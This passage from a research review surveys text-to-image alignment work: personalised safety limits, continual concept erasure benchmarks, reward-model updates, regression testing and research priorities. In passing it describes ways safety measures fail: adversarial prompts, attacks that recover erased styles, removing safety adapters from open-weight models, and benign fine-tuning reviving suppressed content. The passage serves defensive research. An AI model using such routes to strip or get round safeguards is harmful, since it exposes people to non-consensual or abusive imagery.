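The new method did better in both comparisons, but it still failed almost a third of the time, which is too often for a parent who relies on it. GPT-4.1-mini both inferred the users' preferences and judged the images. Its judgments agreed fairly well with human experts' judgments, but that doesn't show that real people with these attributes would want these limits.

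The main argument for personal limits is that much over-refusal comes from applying a cautious standard to people who don't need it. In a 2025 post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. According to The Decoder, Jang also argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create.

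But users can decide only what they themselves are willing to see. They can't consent for a colleague in an uploaded photograph, and their tolerance doesn't protect people who later see the image on social media. Hate is among the seven categories that users can switch on, although its targets are usually other people. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o's image generator gave some of the people affected a say by letting public figures opt out of appearing in images. The system also refused requests for the style of a living artist.

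Lei and colleagues accept that some limits must apply to everyone and propose a minimum set that covers material such as child abuse images. The law requires such limits anyway. But users of an open-weight model could remove the adapter, which would also remove any limits that depend on it.

Guessing limits from someone's religion or health also risks stereotyping, and it requires a service to hold very private information. Lei and colleagues recommend that real systems let people state their limits instead. Their experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests this would preserve much of the benefit. The pass rate was 38.4% with only the personal profile, 51.2% with only a list of accepted and rejected categories, and 64.3% with both.

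## In what order to tackle the research problems

Lamba and colleagues picked five open problems in text-to-image alignment and put them in order. Their survey is also a thesis proposal covering two years of work, so the order reflects one group's plans and not a consensus.

### A two-year plan

| Problem | When | Difficulties they expect | What they hope to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objectives at once | Year 1 | Rewards on different scales; later training can undo earlier gains | Better accuracy, looks and safety without a trade-off |
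| Less human feedback | Year 1 | Knowing where the scorer is unsure; unrepresentative prompts; biased AI judges | Equal alignment with, for example, 50% fewer questions to people |
| Adversarial prompts | Year 2 | An endless variety of attacks; refusals of harmless requests | A model that is much harder to trick |
| Continual updating | Year 2 | Forgetting; noisy feedback; updates that break something | A system that learns from new feedback without drifting |
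| Interpretable rewards | Throughout | Some loss of accuracy | Scores with reasons, and a measure of what the reasons cost |

Lamba and colleagues chose to start with the first two problems partly because they already had the resources to do so, and partly because they thought the second year's work might build on the first year's. Safety training could use the multi-objective method, with a high weight on safety, and continual updating could get new feedback from the active-learning system, which chooses the most informative questions to ask people.

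Meeting the 50% target, which means matching full alignment with half the answers, would prove little unless a random half did clearly worse. Ban and colleagues got almost the same result from 100,000 votes as from 500,000, without any clever selection.

"Without a trade-off" is also a demanding goal. It is realistic only while the starting model can still improve on every objective, which a model already on the Pareto front can't do.

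Lamba and colleagues propose to address adversarial prompts with a game in which one program searches for prompts that break the rules and the generator learns to resist them. Testers would record the number and kind of successful attacks and check quality on harmless prompts. The design is sound, but the plan has no target for either measure.

### Whether the second year depends on the first

Training against attacks needs a second objective, but a simple one may be enough. AdvUnlearn needed only a penalty for changing ordinary images, and image quality clearly fell without that penalty. Balancing two fixed goals like this doesn't require a general method for combining many preferences.

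Giving safety a high weight increases the penalty for unsafe images during training, but someone still has to find the prompts that attackers would use. That search can start in the first year.

Postponing tests under attack could even mislead researchers working on several objectives, because a method that does well on plain prompts may do badly under attack. UCE erased named objects more completely than ESD, but it was much worse at resisting attacks meant to recover Van Gogh's style after erasure. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests covered different concepts.

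Continual updating needs new human judgements mainly when tastes change. A request to remove an artist's style, for example, already specifies what the model should stop drawing. When tastes do change, active learning would reduce the number of labels each update needs, but developers can also collect labels in bulk, as *HPSv3++* did.

Active learning also depends partly on continual updating. People can't answer questions as fast as the model trains, so Lamba and colleagues expect active learning to work in rounds of choosing questions, collecting answers and updating the model. Each round is a small case of continual updating, so the system has to deal with forgetting from the start unless it retrains on all the answers every time.

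### Erasing concepts one after another

Rules change after a model's release, as they did with the EU's ban on intimate images made without consent, and artists can object to imitations of their style at any time.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested two erasure methods by having a version of Stable Diffusion forget 12 styles or 12 objects, one at a time. After each erasure, the researchers checked every erased concept, 12 other styles and 8 other objects. Both methods worked well for the first erasure. With later ones, the erased concepts stayed erased, but the model rapidly lost its ability to draw everything else. After 12 erasures, it produced no meaningful pictures.

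Starting again from the original weights and erasing the whole list together preserved much more. But if every concept takes the same amount of training, starting over after each of 12 requests takes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 erasures instead of 12, and 100 requests take 5,050. Starting over is still practical for very fast methods such as UCE.

Lee, Mai and colleagues trace the collapse to drift, the distance d between the current and original weights. If L is the model's error on things it should still draw, they show that approximately

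change in L ≤ ‖∇L‖ · d + ½ ‖H‖ · d²

where ∇L is the slope of the error at the original weights and H its curvature. A small d therefore limits the damage. Drift grew with every request in the sequential runs but hardly grew when they erased all the concepts together. The difference remained even when both approaches had used the same number of training steps, so extra training alone doesn't explain it.

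Penalising large updates, changing only the most relevant weights, or merging separately erased models all reduced the drift. Concepts similar to the erased one still suffered most. To protect them, the team removed the part of each update g that would affect related concepts:

g' = g − P·g

where P projects onto the directions of those concepts' embeddings. If g is (3, 4) and the related concept lies along the first axis, g' is (0, 4). This preserved related concepts best, and combining it with the other remedies helped further.

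This projection method did much worse in a longer test. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities one by one from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, FID measures the distance between the edited model's images and the original model's.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID on ordinary captions |
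|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 303.9 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

CEASE, the team's own method, builds on SPEED, an earlier method that calculates new weights directly. UCE got a perfect score of 0% for erased celebrities, but the model had stopped drawing any recognisable celebrities, and its pictures no longer matched ordinary captions. Testing only the erased concepts would have missed both problems.

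Wu, Lu and colleagues explain the collapse by writing each edit as Δ_i = α_i β_iᵀ. For a prompt with embedding c, β_iᵀc sets how strongly the prompt triggers edit i, and α_i is the direction in which the edit pushes the output. Suppose 100 edits each shift the output for an unrelated prompt by 0.01. The total shift is 1 if they all push in the same direction, but 0.1 if their directions are at right angles to each other.

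When CEASE detects interference between edits, it removes the main directions of earlier edits from the new one. It also stops edits from changing the model's response to "a person", the shared replacement for all the erased celebrities. It needs no further training. These results show that long sequences of edits are possible on an old model, but not how well the erasures resist attacks.

### Updating preferences without losing old ones

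Reward models need updates too. *HPSv3++* reports that as a generator trained on scores from an older reward model, HPSv3, its images became more alike. The standard deviation of the scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as a result, which left less information for ranking the images.

To teach the scorer about newer images, they computed one gradient from new comparisons and one from old comparisons at each step. If the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the new one:

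g = g_new − ( g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖² ) · g_old

With g_new = (−1, 2) and g_old = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). After this stage, the scorer matched HPSv3 on the older HPDv3 test, predicting about 77% of choices. This shows no sign of forgetting, although the new scorer also used a newer network.

This protection makes sense when new labels add knowledge about better generators. It could do harm when tastes or rules have changed, because the −1 that the formula removes may be the correction people want. In that case, developers would first have to find the outdated comparisons and relabel or delete them. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of diffusion alignment that existing preference benchmarks are static, so they can't show whether a scorer still matches people's tastes as they change.

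Generators can also forget. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two common remedies, limiting changes to the weights and replaying examples from earlier training. A diffusion model can produce its own examples for replay, but its denoising can get worse if it keeps learning from them. Training the new model to match the old one's noise predictions at every step reduces this problem.

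The training method may also affect how much a model forgets. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on sequences of visual tasks, though it still caused a meaningful amount. It is unclear whether this result carries over to image generators.

Developers need not update a model for everyone when one person's preferences change. *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a system that follows a user's changing preferences in real time over several rounds. With such a system, developers could reserve shared updates for changes that affect many people. Lamba and colleagues suggest learning from users' edits and repeated attempts, but developers would need to interpret this evidence carefully, because someone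 who asks for another picture may dislike the first or may simply want a choice.

### Regression tests after every update

A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken what worked before. For an image generator, it should cover the new rule, all earlier rules, permitted subjects close to prohibited ones, and unrelated requests. Lee, Mai and colleagues tested all four, but only with ordinary prompts. They list attacks on repeatedly updated models as future work.

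Model updates that aren't meant to affect safety need the same tests. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmless images can make a model generate suppressed content again. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer could fine-tune a copy on a few harmless styles, as users will, and repeat the safety tests on it.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If each of 50 updates removes 1% of the model's remaining ability to follow permitted prompts, each loss is hard to notice, but only about 60% of that ability is left at the end. Developers should also compare each version with the original, except where they meant to change the model's behaviour.

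Small samples make gradual losses harder to find. Lee, Mai and colleagues generated 40 images for each style. If a model draws a style correctly 95% of the time, chance typically moves the result by about 3 percentage points, so 40 images are enough to detect a collapse but not a loss of 1%. Running many tests also creates false alarms. If 100 checks are each wrong 5% of the time, about five will fail after an update that changed nothing. Repeating failed checks with new images would remove most of these false alarms.

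Lamba and colleagues suggest putting updates into small adapters, which developers can store as separate versions and switch off if a test fails. This makes mistakes easier to reverse, but users of an open-weight model could also switch off a safety adapter.

### Progress and priorities elsewhere

Other groups have not followed the order of the plan. By December 2026, they had published results on all five problems.

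| Problem | Results so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Several objectives | Preference and checklist rewards together beat either alone on FLUX.2-dev | Hard limits on prohibited images during training |
| Less human feedback | 100,000 votes gave about three quarters of the gain from 5.6 million | Choosing questions before people answer them |
| Adversarial prompts | BLOCK cut attack success on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 58–67% to 25–37% | Strong resistance on current models |
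| Continual updating | CEASE erased 100 celebrities in sequence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attacks after each update; changed tastes |
| Interpretable rewards | Checklists with 182,230 questions improved tuning | Audits of the questions |

Liu and colleagues recommend three directions but give no timetable: methods that respect disagreement between people, methods that need few or no human labels, and "self-alignment", in which a generator evaluates its own images. To handle disagreement, they cite an approach that finds groups with different tastes and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. If 60% of people like painterly cups and 40% like photographs, it would look for pictures acceptable to both groups.

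Safety is not among their three directions, although they describe existing safety training as brittle. Self-alignment is unlikely to fill this gap, because one such method, CANDOR, can strengthen harmful content, and because a generator can't determine whether the person in a picture consented, even if it can judge whether the picture is realistic.

*Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si et al., 2025) calls the cost of computation the most pressing challenge, followed by the cost of human preference data. It then discusses multiple objectives, evaluation, interpretability and finally safety. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *Preference alignment on diffusion models*, gives more prominence to misaligned values and bias. Cheaper computation would also help with every other problem, because researchers could repeat experiments, many of which now test each setting only once.

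All three surveys address feedback and competing preferences early. But they mainly cover preference and reward methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that safety research can come later.

### Measurement first or safety first

Without reliable tests, researchers can't tell whether work on the other problems has succeeded. FID and CLIPScore barely reflected the damage that the safety method DES did to prompt-following, and two AI judges gave conflicting results on whether millions of extra votes had improved a scorer. Liu and colleagues also warn against evaluating a model with the reward model used to train it, or a similar one.

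Better measurement can take fairly little human annotation. To show that GenEval had drifted, Kamath and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many human judgements as annotators produced for *HPSv3++*. But researchers can't finish improving measurement before they start on the other problems. GenEval worked reasonably well in 2023 but became misleading as generators improved, and new safety methods can cause damage that nobody thought to test for.

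The argument for tackling safety first is that legal duties already apply, so providers can't postpone safeguards. This is a better reason for providers to prioritize safety than for researchers to do so, because a company that hosts its model can add prompt and image checks now. Research on the weights matters more for open-weight models.

Because the EU ban ties adequate safeguards to the state of the art, a published improvement in safety could raise the legal standard for every provider. But providers also have to show that their safeguards work, so safety research needs good measurement from the beginning.

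These results suggest a different order, which none of the surveys proposes. A group could start with a small set of tests covering attacks, permitted requests and human ratings, and rerun it after every update. It would begin work on attacks and on multiple objectives together, setting a minimum level for safety instead of an adjustable weight. Updates for new rules could also start at once, because the rules specify what to change. Active learning and updates for changing tastes could come later, since existing votes and automatically created labels support useful training. This order would suit a provider or a large laboratory better than a doctoral student, who may have no team of testers to attack the model.
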